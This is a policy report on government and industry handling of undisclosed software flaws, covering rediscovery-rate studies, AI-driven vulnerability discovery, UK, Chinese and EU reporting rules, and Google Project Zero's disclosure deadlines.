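The comparison makes the NSA's conduct in 2017 look worse, since a public warning like this one would have helped administrators then. It is weaker evidence that the agency had become readier to give up its best tools. EternalBlue let an attacker break into a computer directly over the network, while the certificate flaw required a way to get the forged program or website to a victim. The certificate flaw also undermined checks that the government's own Windows machines relied on. An agency that favoured spying could therefore have reported this flaw and kept another EternalBlue.

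### RAND's 207 exploits

In both cases the NSA knew about a flaw before the vendor did. American officials have long defended keeping such flaws secret when they believe "nobody but us" can find or use them. For years they had almost no data to test that belief.

Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, got data from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits. They called the group BUSBY to conceal its identity, and thought its collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each one, they checked whether the flaw behind it had since become public. Outsiders had disclosed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, and BUSBY had given away eight more. Another 66 were still secret and worked on current software, and 13 were in products that nobody maintained any longer. Vendors had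 unknowingly removed 21 flaws while rewriting code. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

Some exploits were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart estimated how long secrets last using survival analysis, a method from medicine for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. Among the 127 exploits with suitable records, a quarter became public within about a year and a half, half within 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They estimated the average life at 6.9 years by extending the survival curve beyond the data. They found no type of flaw or software that reliably predicted a long or short life.

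They also estimated what share of a stockpile outsiders would find in a year. They divided the 14 years into year-long windows, removed exploits that had become public in earlier windows, and calculated the share that became public in each. The median was 5.76%, which they rounded to 5.7%. People usually cite this figure when arguing for retention. With 90-day windows the median was 0.87%, and over the whole period about 40% of the exploits had become public.

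That figure is hard to reconcile with their survival curve. If outsiders found 5.7% of the flaws each year, only a quarter would be public after five years, but the curve shows half. Reaching half in five years would take a yearly rate of about 13%. Part of the difference is probably that the yearly calculation included flaws that had been removed in a code rewrite or had an uncertain status, while the survival analysis excluded them. The yearly figures also varied widely, and a median hides a few bad years. An official who took 5.7% as the risk for a flaw that still works on current software might well underestimate that risk by half.

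Neither number counts flaws that a spy agency rediscovers and keeps secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of secrecy mainly worry about adversaries finding them in secret. Ablon and Bogart acknowledged that the overlap between two secret stockpiles could be higher, because both sides look for similar flaws with similar techniques, or lower, because each side needs only a few ways into any one product.

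Logan Brown, who ran another exploit seller, Exodus Intelligence, put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a maximum of three, in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Shelf life doesn't depend only on rediscovery, because an exploit can also stop working when a vendor rewrites its code. The exploit developers RAND interviewed thought this was the more common cause. But RAND's own data include nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, and seven of those had become public, after less than a year and a half on average. The sample is tiny, but it fits the worry that a seller has other customers.

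### Duplicate reports in browsers and phones

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often a flaw reported to a software maker was independently reported by a second person. The first version, published in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to Naked Security. But many of the duplicates in the Chrome records came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person filing several reports. After checking the records by hand, the team published a revised version in October with 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity.

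| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The difference from RAND's estimates is largest over short periods. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. RAND's figure for 90 days was under 1%.

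The main reason is that the two teams studied different flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted exploits that would last, and skilled people looking for such flaws may search where others don't. The flaws that Herr and colleagues counted came from crowds of researchers, many competing for rewards and some using the same tools. Many of those flaws might never have led to a usable exploit. The teams also made different comparisons. RAND compared one private collection with everything that became public, while Herr and colleagues compared reports from different people, including the vendor's own testers.

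Their method also misses many rediscoveries. Once a patch is public, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so they could count duplicates only between the first report and the fix. They could not count rediscoveries by criminals or spies, who don't file reports. Some projects keep poor records. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. On the other hand, some researchers read about one flaw and then look nearby, so their finds aren't entirely independent and inflate the count.

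Herr and colleagues warned against applying their rediscovery rate to a government stockpile, whose contents outsiders cannot describe. The Shadow Brokers' leak revealed part of the NSA's stockpile. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already used one in attacks, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues advised treating the resulting 20% rate sceptically, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's collection leaked.

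Later researchers have used the rate of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) does this for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and concludes that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find more. This matters to one argument for keeping a flaw secret, which is that software contains so many others that fixing one hardly helps.

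### From a yearly rate to a lasting risk

A small yearly risk adds up when an agency keeps a flaw for years. Let r be the chance that someone else finds the flaw in a given year. The chance that nobody finds it that year is 1 − r, and the chance that nobody finds it for t years in a row is (1 − r)^t. The chance that at least one other party has it after t years is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^t

The results depend heavily on r:

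| Yearly rate r | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| 15% | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The first rate is RAND's headline figure. The second is the low end of the original Herr estimate, and is not far above the rate that fits RAND's survival curve. The third is hypothetical. An agency that keeps a flaw for five years, about as long as the NSA used EternalBlue, will probably still be the only one that has it if the rate is 5.7%, but probably not if the rate is 15%.

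The formula treats r as constant, but it varies from year to year and from flaw to flaw. Suppose half the flaws in a stockpile are easy to find, with a 28% yearly chance of rediscovery, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. Using the average of 15%, the formula predicts that other people will have found 56% of the stockpile after five years. They will actually have found about 45%, because they find the easy flaws early and rarely find the hard ones. An agency that could tell the two apart would disclose the easy ones and keep the rest, but RAND looked for characteristics that would distinguish them and found none.

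The risk is also higher for a whole stockpile than for one flaw. Even at a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%, an agency holding 20 unrelated flaws has about a 69% chance that someone else will find at least one of them within a year. The formula also leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked. A thief may take the whole collection at once, including flaws nobody else would have found for decades.

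### What AI does to the rate

AI could raise r by making flaws easier to find. In the years these studies cover, finding a serious flaw in mature software usually took a skilled person a lot of time. If anyone can now run a model over the same code, many more people will be looking, and people who use the same model may well find the same flaws.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Fort tested whether cheaper models could spot the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, reporting the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His company, AISLE, sells a rival system for finding flaws and so had a commercial interest in the result. In one test, he gave eight models a function from the operating system FreeBSD that contained a 17-year-old flaw. He also gave them some context, including that one of the values the function handled came from the network. All eight spotted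 the flaw. The smallest, an openly available model, cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder to identify. One open model identified the whole problem from the isolated code, another identified part of it, and a third classified the code as safe.

These models had a lot of help. FreeBSD contains a vast amount of code, and the test began with the one function that Anthropic had already shown to be faulty. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this criticism and adds that the models also received hints about what to look for. A reader of Fort's article then tried one of the models on the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. When Fort ran six models three times each on both versions, they always caught the real flaw, but only one cleared the repaired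 code every time, and three never did. A model that flags both versions hasn't shown that it could find the flaw among thousands of harmless functions.

AISLE tried to answer the criticism with a program that scans whole codebases without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as the cheapest one in the first test. An outside tester, clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the program with two open models on about 50 files from the relevant part of FreeBSD. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made this less clear. Because a cheap model can be run many times, a defender can't take much reassurance from one miss. However, all these testers knew there was a flaw to find, and an attacker without that knowledge would have to check every false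 alarm.

Better evidence comes from cases where several people found the same flaw before it was published. Dnsmasq is a small program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses. In May 2026 its maintainer, Simon Kelley, announced fixes for six serious flaws, in a message that Coopersmith (2026) passed on in *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation*. Kelley wrote that AI-based security research had gone through something of a revolution and that he had spent months weeding out duplicate reports. In CERT/CC's notice, Cullen and Jaconski credit four separate reporters for one of the six flaws and two for another. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also flagged patterns matching four of the six before they were listed in the public catalogue.

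The flaw with four reporters had an entry dated 11 February in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2291 dnsmasq* (2026), three months before the fix was public. The Zero Day Initiative's *dnsmasq DNS Response Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) lists another report to the vendor on 31 March. Kelley concluded that if the "good guys" had found these flaws so many times, the "bad guys" could have too, and that long periods of secrecy were "kind of pointless". He decided to fix most flaws publicly as soon as possible.

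OpenAI gives a more striking example in *Patch the Planet* (2026). During safety tests, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin. Researchers at that contest win prizes for demonstrating unknown flaws. Five of the six teams due to attack Firefox then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. Contestants keep their flaws secret until the contest, so this may be rare evidence that an AI developer and several outside teams had found the same flaw. But the teams haven't said whether they were all relying on it.

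These cases were noticed because the finders overlapped, so they can't show how often overlap happens. During one FreeBSD release cycle, by contrast, FreeBSD credited Anthropic with three security advisories and AISLE with three others, which AISLE says covered flaws that Anthropic did not find or report. This would be expected if a large operating system still has many flaws and each search finds only some of them. Dnsmasq is far smaller, so separate searches are more likely to find the same flaws. The double discovery in PHP in October 2026 and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately are further cases of overlap, but they don't show how common it is either.

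We found no measured rediscovery rate for the AI era. The 50% in the table could be too high for a subtle flaw in a large commercial product and too low for an obvious one in a small open-source program. AI also helps vendors find and fix flaws sooner. OpenAI reported that its researchers found flaws in Chrome and that Google fixed three of them within days of the flawed code being added. Such early fixes protect users and leave spy agencies with fewer flaws to keep secret.

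A higher rediscovery rate makes long secrecy much harder to defend, but it has less effect on brief use. At a yearly rate of 50%, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within three months is about 16%, compared with 97% over five years. An agency with an urgent target might accept the three-month risk, which supports Daniel's suggestion of using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it. Short use can also be enough for exploit buyers, since one development team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were satisfied if an exploit lasted a year.

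AI developers are now well placed to measure r because they hold thousands of flaws they have found but not yet reported. They could record when they found each flaw and count how many of those flaws someone else reports first. The count would miss flaws that attackers found and kept secret, but it would provide the first large sample from the period in which governments and companies have to make these decisions.

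## How Britain, China and the European Union handle undisclosed flaws

The US process governs flaws that federal agencies know about and puts no duty on private companies. Britain has a similar arrangement, but its defensive cyber agency leads it. China makes companies tell the government about flaws in their own products within 48 hours, often before a patch exists. The European Union also makes companies report to the authorities, but only when attackers are already using the flaw.

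### Britain's Equities Process

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which protects British networks. In November 2018, a year after the White House released its charter, GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it kept some flaws secret and published its procedure for deciding which ones.

The procedure starts from the presumption that disclosure is in the national interest. Officials may keep a flaw only if there is a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process* by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog for British surveillance. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought it would be naive to disclose everything. He also defended the NCSC's place inside GCHQ. If it were separate, he argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, the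 intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say over them.

A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, and an Equity Board both take part in each decision. The board usually has a chair from the NCSC and brings in other departments "as required". An oversight committee led by the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process works and considers cases that the board refers to it. In exceptional cases the chief executive can refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*.

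Tech Monitor reproduced the criteria, which come under three headings:

- **Possible remediation.** Officials ask whether there is a workable way to release the flaw and whether releasing it would itself harm national security.
- **Operational necessity.** They ask what intelligence the flaw could provide, how much they depend on it, and whether disclosing it would affect other operations or partners.
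- **Defensive risk.** They ask how likely someone else is to find and exploit the flaw, which technology or sector is exposed, how much damage an attack could do, and whether users can protect themselves without a patch.

Defensive risk includes harm to companies and private citizens in Britain and allied countries. If GCHQ found the flaw in the hospitals' file server, its officials would have to consider French and American hospitals as well as British ones. The US charter has no question specifically about harm to users in allied countries.

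The process exempts some of the flaws GCHQ knows about, including those the United States has shared with Britain. SecurityWeek reports that the US process has a matching exemption. The agency that finds a flaw may already have reviewed it, but a US review may give little weight to British hospitals. If the NSA had shared EternalBlue under these rules, GCHQ could have kept it secret without any British review, even though the worm built on it later disrupted hospitals across England.

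### What the British watchdog found

The director of GCHQ asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to oversee the process, at first without any legal requirement. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* records that inspectors watched an Equity Board meeting that year, visited GCHQ twice and recommended changes to how it made decisions. SecurityWeek had expected less from the oversight, because the law forbids the commissioner to jeopardise intelligence operations.

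IPCO's inspectors saw evidence that GCHQ was deciding individual cases carefully, but questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. This is a serious gap, because each decision to retain a flaw may look reasonable while the total risk from the stockpile keeps growing. IPCO also wanted better oversight by ministers and expected GCHQ to start sending the Foreign Secretary an annual report.

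In December 2022, new regulations made the commissioner's oversight a statutory duty. In January of that year, inspectors had again found that decisions were reasoned and supported by adequate evidence and records, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*. They also asked how GCHQ, which runs the process for the whole government, made sure that it covered flaws found or bought by other public authorities. The United States had the same problem, and most of its agencies were outside its process for years.

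The public has learned little more since then. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among the duties the office took on without extra funding, but reports no separate findings on it. IPCO had begun reporting by theme and covering only the compliance problems it considered most significant. Its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

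Unlike the United States, Britain therefore has an outside inspector who reads the case files and publishes conclusions. But when Britain made its process public in 2018, it added no requirement to publish how many flaws were disclosed or retained. Sean Sullivan of the security firm F-Secure told SecurityWeek that the percentage retained would help the public check whether disclosure really was the default. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* welcomed the publication but objected that the decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence agencies. The industry group wanted companies and non-governmental organisations to be included too.

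In 2019, for example, the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of older Windows computers over the network without a password. Microsoft considered it so serious that it issued patches even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. BlueKeep resembled EternalBlue in its severity, so disclosing it is better evidence of willingness to give up a powerful tool than the NSA's disclosure of a certificate flaw in 2020.

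The evidence is still incomplete because GCHQ didn't explain how it learned of BlueKeep. *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Weaver, 2019) suggested three possibilities: GCHQ might have found the flaw and reported it at once, used it until an adversary learned of it, or caught an adversary using it. Weaver thought all three would reflect well on the agency, but in the second case users would have been at risk for as long as GCHQ kept the flaw secret. He urged GCHQ to reveal which account was true, since this would tell an adversary nothing new.

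### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), Cyberspace Administration and Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products. The provisions took effect that September. "Network products" include hardware and software.

Vendors must give China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology details of flaws in their products within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The report must include the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics, and the vendor can't wait until it has a patch. Vendors must also keep a channel open for people to report flaws and store records of those reports for at least six months.

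The regulation's duties to report and repair flaws fall on the "network product provider", according to the summary in Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). Article 6 only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to report flaws, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* shows. Accounts of the regulation often extend the reporting duty beyond providers. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) said that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, and Lawfare described a 48-hour deadline for researchers.

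A finder who was only encouraged to report to MIIT could still be penalized for not doing so. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library that a vast number of programs use. He reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. MIIT said it learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later, and it suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The suspension was milder than a fine, but it showed other Chinese companies that the ministry expected them to report flaws they found in foreign software.

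The limits on publication apply to finders as well as vendors. Finders may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the vendor and MIIT, according to B2B Cyber Security. They also may not give unpublished details to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could report the file-server flaw to the software's foreign maintainers, but could not privately warn foreign hospitals.

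### Do the reports help China's hackers?

The regulation requires MIIT to pass the reports on to a notification centre run by the police and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC shared flaw reports with partners that included an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Other partners were a university and a security company with past links to military hacking.

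This shows that people involved in spying could access the reports, but not that they used a particular report in an attack. According to B2B Cyber Security, the authors assume that the database supplied the steady stream of new Chinese zero-days. This suspicion is reasonable because a vendor's report would save hackers the work of finding the flaw and might reach them weeks before a patch. However, no public evidence traces a flaw from a vendor's report to MIIT through to an attack.

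Microsoft wrote in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that groups based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. In one of several examples, researchers demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server at a Chinese hacking contest in October 2021, and Microsoft saw attackers using it within days.

The Exchange case suggests that flaws can move quickly from Chinese researchers to attackers, but this flaw seems to have come through a contest rather than a vendor's report to the ministry. SolarWinds patched another of Microsoft's examples, a flaw in its file-transfer program, in July 2021, before the regulation took effect. Defenders around the world also caught far more zero-days in 2021 than in earlier years, so some of the increase Microsoft saw may have had other causes, including better detection.

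The Chinese authorities present the regulation as a defensive measure. According to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021), its stated purpose is to standardise how people find, report, repair and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks. The regulation also forbids organisations and individuals from using flaws in ways that endanger network security. The Chinese government denies sponsoring hackers and accuses the United States of hoarding flaws itself. Officials can use a central database to warn important users and press slow vendors, but the database is also useful to an intelligence service. China has published no equities process, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone argues on users' behalf when the security services want to exploit a flaw.

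### The European Union's 24-hour rule

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It became law in 2024 and will apply in full from December 2027, but its duty to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

Manufacturers, including software companies, must report any "actively exploited" flaw in their products. The definition, which Brombach (2026) quotes in *CRA Reporting*, requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. This rule does not require manufacturers to report a dangerous flaw they know about if no one has exploited it.

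The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw in its product is being exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must send a final report no later than 14 days after a patch or other corrective measure becomes available. It files these reports on a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they go to ENISA and a national incident-response team.

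In October 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against the plan. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a running list of unpatched flaws, that hostile states would try to steal it, and that European governments might use it for surveillance. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes. They also wanted the deadline to be 72 hours after a fix became available, so that the authorities wouldn't hold details of flaws that users couldn't yet repair.

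Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited the information at risk. The early warning doesn't have to explain how the flaw works. The 72-hour notification gives only general information about the flaw and the attack, and the final report contains the detailed description. For security reasons, the national team that first receives a notification can also delay sharing it with other countries (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). In exceptional cases, the team can at first withhold most of the details even from ENISA. A supplementary regulation adopted in 2026 sets the conditions for such delays.

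These safeguards make the database less useful to a thief, but not worthless. A thief who learns which part of a product attackers are exploiting knows where to look, and AI models find flaws much more easily when someone has narrowed the search. But each flaw on the list is already known to at least one attacker, so keeping it from the authorities protects users less than withholding a flaw no attacker has found. An early warning may also help defenders stop attacks already under way.

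ENISA's reporting platform was still unavailable in late June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). Brombach wrote that it wasn't ready on 3 September, eight days before manufacturers had to use it. It was running by 14 September, when Markovic (2026) reported the launch in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Many manufacturers may not have known they had to use it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

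We found no published figures for how many reports were made in the first three months, or how often national teams delayed sharing them, so it is too early to say whether manufacturers are complying or whether the reports have helped stop any attacks.

### What an AI developer would have to do

None of these rules was written mainly for a company whose AI model finds flaws in other people's software. If such a model found the missing password check in the hospitals' file server, the developer's duties would depend on where it operated, what it sold and whom it told about the flaw.

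The British process binds only the government, so it would require nothing of a developer. But IPCO defines an "equity" as any vulnerability known to GCHQ, which seems broad enough to include one that a company has reported. A developer that told the NCSC before the maintainers might therefore give GCHQ the chance to keep the flaw secret. It could avoid most of that risk by telling the maintainers first, or at the same time.

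European law would not require the developer to report the flaw to the authorities either, because that duty falls on the maker of the affected product, here the company that sells the storage box. Even if the model wrote a working exploit, a test on the developer's own computers would not count as active exploitation. But if the developer found evidence of real attacks and told the vendor, the vendor would have 24 hours to send its early warning. The developer could also report the flaw to the authorities voluntarily.

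An AI developer that sells software in the EU is a manufacturer, so it must report exploited flaws in its own products. From December 2027, if it finds a flaw in a component it has built into its product, including an open-source one, it will also have to tell whoever maintains that component. This duty would apply to a developer that shipped the file server's code in its own product, but not to one that only scanned the server.

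In China, the 48-hour duty also binds only the product's provider. A Chinese AI developer that found the file-server flaw would be encouraged, but not required, to report it, though after Alibaba's experience it might not want to treat reporting as optional. It could tell the foreign maintainers, but the limits on publication and on sharing details abroad would apply. For example, it could not send an unpublished finding to a foreign security firm for checking.

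A developer outside China could still trigger the Chinese rule by reporting a flaw to a Chinese vendor, which would then have two days to inform MIIT. This is hardest to handle when many companies use the same open-source code. If a Chinese company sold storage boxes containing the file server, warning that company early could put the flaw in a government database while the maintainers were still writing the patch. Not warning the company would keep the flaw secret for longer, but its customers would get their update later than everyone else.

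## Google Project Zero and the fixed disclosure deadline

In most countries no law governs when private researchers publish a flaw, so they set their own rules. The best known come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. Since 2014 it has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, and it normally publishes the details even if they miss the deadline. It plans to cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

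### From mailing lists to 45 days

In the early 1990s, researchers who reported flaws privately could wait indefinitely for a fix. Some gave up and posted their findings, often with a working exploit, to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. They called this full disclosure and argued that vendors ignored flaws their customers didn't know about. Vendors replied that the posts gave criminals the means to attack. In 2001, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

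CERT/CC had coordinated reports since 1988 and generally waited for a fix before publishing. In October 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It could move the date if attackers were already using the flaw, if the threat was especially serious or trivial, or if the fix required changing an established standard.

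Supporters of full disclosure thought 45 days was too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he doubted that any policy could satisfy both camps. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day limit, but also allows for negotiating other dates with vendors.

International standards came later and dealt mainly with vendors. ISO/IEC 30111, first published in 2013, describes how a vendor should investigate and fix a reported flaw. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how a vendor should receive reports and tell users about fixes. Neither sets a deadline in days, so a vendor can follow both and still take a year to fix a flaw.

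### Why a threat to publish works

Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws were disclosed for more than a decade before trying a fixed deadline. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

The vendor in the file-server case has a similar reason to wait. Suppose fixing the storage box now instead of next spring would cost an extra $200,000, because engineers would have to stop work on another product. The expected loss from waiting is $1 million, mostly to the hospitals. If the vendor expects to bear 5% of that loss, or $50,000, it saves money by waiting.

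A publication date makes waiting more expensive for the vendor. If the flaw becomes public while the box is still vulnerable, more attackers will know about it, and the hospitals will learn that the vendor had three months' warning. Suppose the expected loss rises to $3 million and the vendor's share of it to 20%. Waiting would then cost the vendor an expected $600,000, so it pays for the early fix. If it finishes before the deadline, the finder doesn't have to publish an unpatched flaw.

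However, vendors have to believe that Project Zero will publish at the deadline. Project Zero reports hundreds of flaws to the same few companies, so an extension for one flaw would encourage them to ask for more. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts five exceptions in 12 years. The team's FAQ has ten entries for these exceptions, but they cover five episodes, including one set of flaws in the modems of Samsung phones.

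Publishing an unpatched flaw still puts users at risk. Project Zero has argued that it neither helps nor hinders attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find a substitute for the published one. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument was reasonable when exploits took experts weeks to write, but it is weaker now that AI models can write them quickly.

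The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using, because secrecy protects users less once an attacker knows the flaw. Many patches take longer than seven days, and four of the ten listed extensions were for flaws under attack.

### The 2015 dispute with Microsoft

On 11 January 2015 Project Zero published details of a flaw in Windows that let a program already running on a computer gain administrator privileges. Microsoft had scheduled a fix for its monthly update two days later and had asked Google to wait.

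Chris Betz of Microsoft's security response team accused Google of putting its own rule ahead of customers. The complaint, according to Tech Brew, was that Google wanted a "gotcha" moment. Betz argued that attackers rarely exploited privately reported flaws before a fix came out, but did so far more often when someone published the details early. He also pointed out that Microsoft had to test each update on a huge range of computers, so a rushed patch could itself do damage.

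Project Zero argued that Microsoft had known the disclosure date for 90 days. A few days earlier, Ben Hawkes, one of its researchers, had defended deadlines on the grounds that they give vendors a fair amount of time to work and respect users' right to know about their risks. If Google granted a two-day extension, it would also have to judge every later request from its competitors, perhaps for two weeks or two months.

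Microsoft had the better argument about this flaw, since its patch was ready and no user gained much from learning the details two days early. But vendors have little reason to hurry if they can negotiate each deadline, so Google's argument for a fixed rule was stronger. In February 2015 Google compromised by giving vendors 14 more days if they committed to releasing a patch within that time. This fixed extension accommodated monthly update schedules without making every deadline negotiable.

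### Time to install the patch

A deadline for the vendor does not make hospitals install the update. In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing the details of flaws on day 90 even if the patch had come out much earlier. It hoped vendors would release patches sooner so that customers had more time to install them. According to Willis (2021), who managed the policy, patches did not arrive noticeably faster, and vendors kept complaining that details came out before most users had updated.

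From 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. If the maker of the storage box released its update on day 80, the details would appear on day 110. A vendor that missed the deadline got no delay. Willis admitted that withholding details would make it harder for defenders to judge the risk, test the patch and write rules for detecting attacks. He expected to shorten both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the 90-day limit was still in force four years later.

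### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and the security company SecurityFocus to study the effect of publishing a flaw on how soon vendors patched it. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors.

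The result depends on the statistical adjustments. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the team's figures for 2001 to 2003 and found that the simple comparison did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they keep the worst ones private and vendors fix those first, private reporting will look faster than it is. Arora and colleagues also measured what happened after disclosure, whereas a deadline is meant to get vendors to release a patch before disclosure.

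Publicity may have less effect on the people who install patches. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws and found that releasing exploits before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem more urgently, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' findings, because a vendor can release a patch quickly and its customers can still take months to install it.

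By Project Zero's own count, 1,927 flaws fell under its 90-day limit between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension, leaving 60 that Project Zero published without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. In a separate study, the team found that vendors' average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 in the three years to 2021.

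The figures have no comparison group, though, and vendors were improving their update systems for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports at the expense of flaws reported without a deadline. The figures would then reflect a deadline getting one flaw fixed sooner while another, perhaps a worse one, waits longer.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The 90-day rule is based on the assumption that one vendor can fix the problem. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in how processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. A malicious program could use those traces to infer passwords or keys belonging to other programs. The flaws, which became known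 as Spectre and Meltdown, affected most computers and phones in use.

No chip maker could fix this alone, so makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to change their products too, and some of those changes slowed computers down. Project Zero extended its deadline, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

The companies in the agreement, including Google, which runs a large cloud business, had months to prepare. Smaller cloud providers and some open-source operating system projects got little or no notice. Intel told some large customers but did not inform the US government until the news was out. CERT/CC had no advance notice either. In its first public note, it advised that fully removing the flaw required replacing the processor, but it soon changed that advice.

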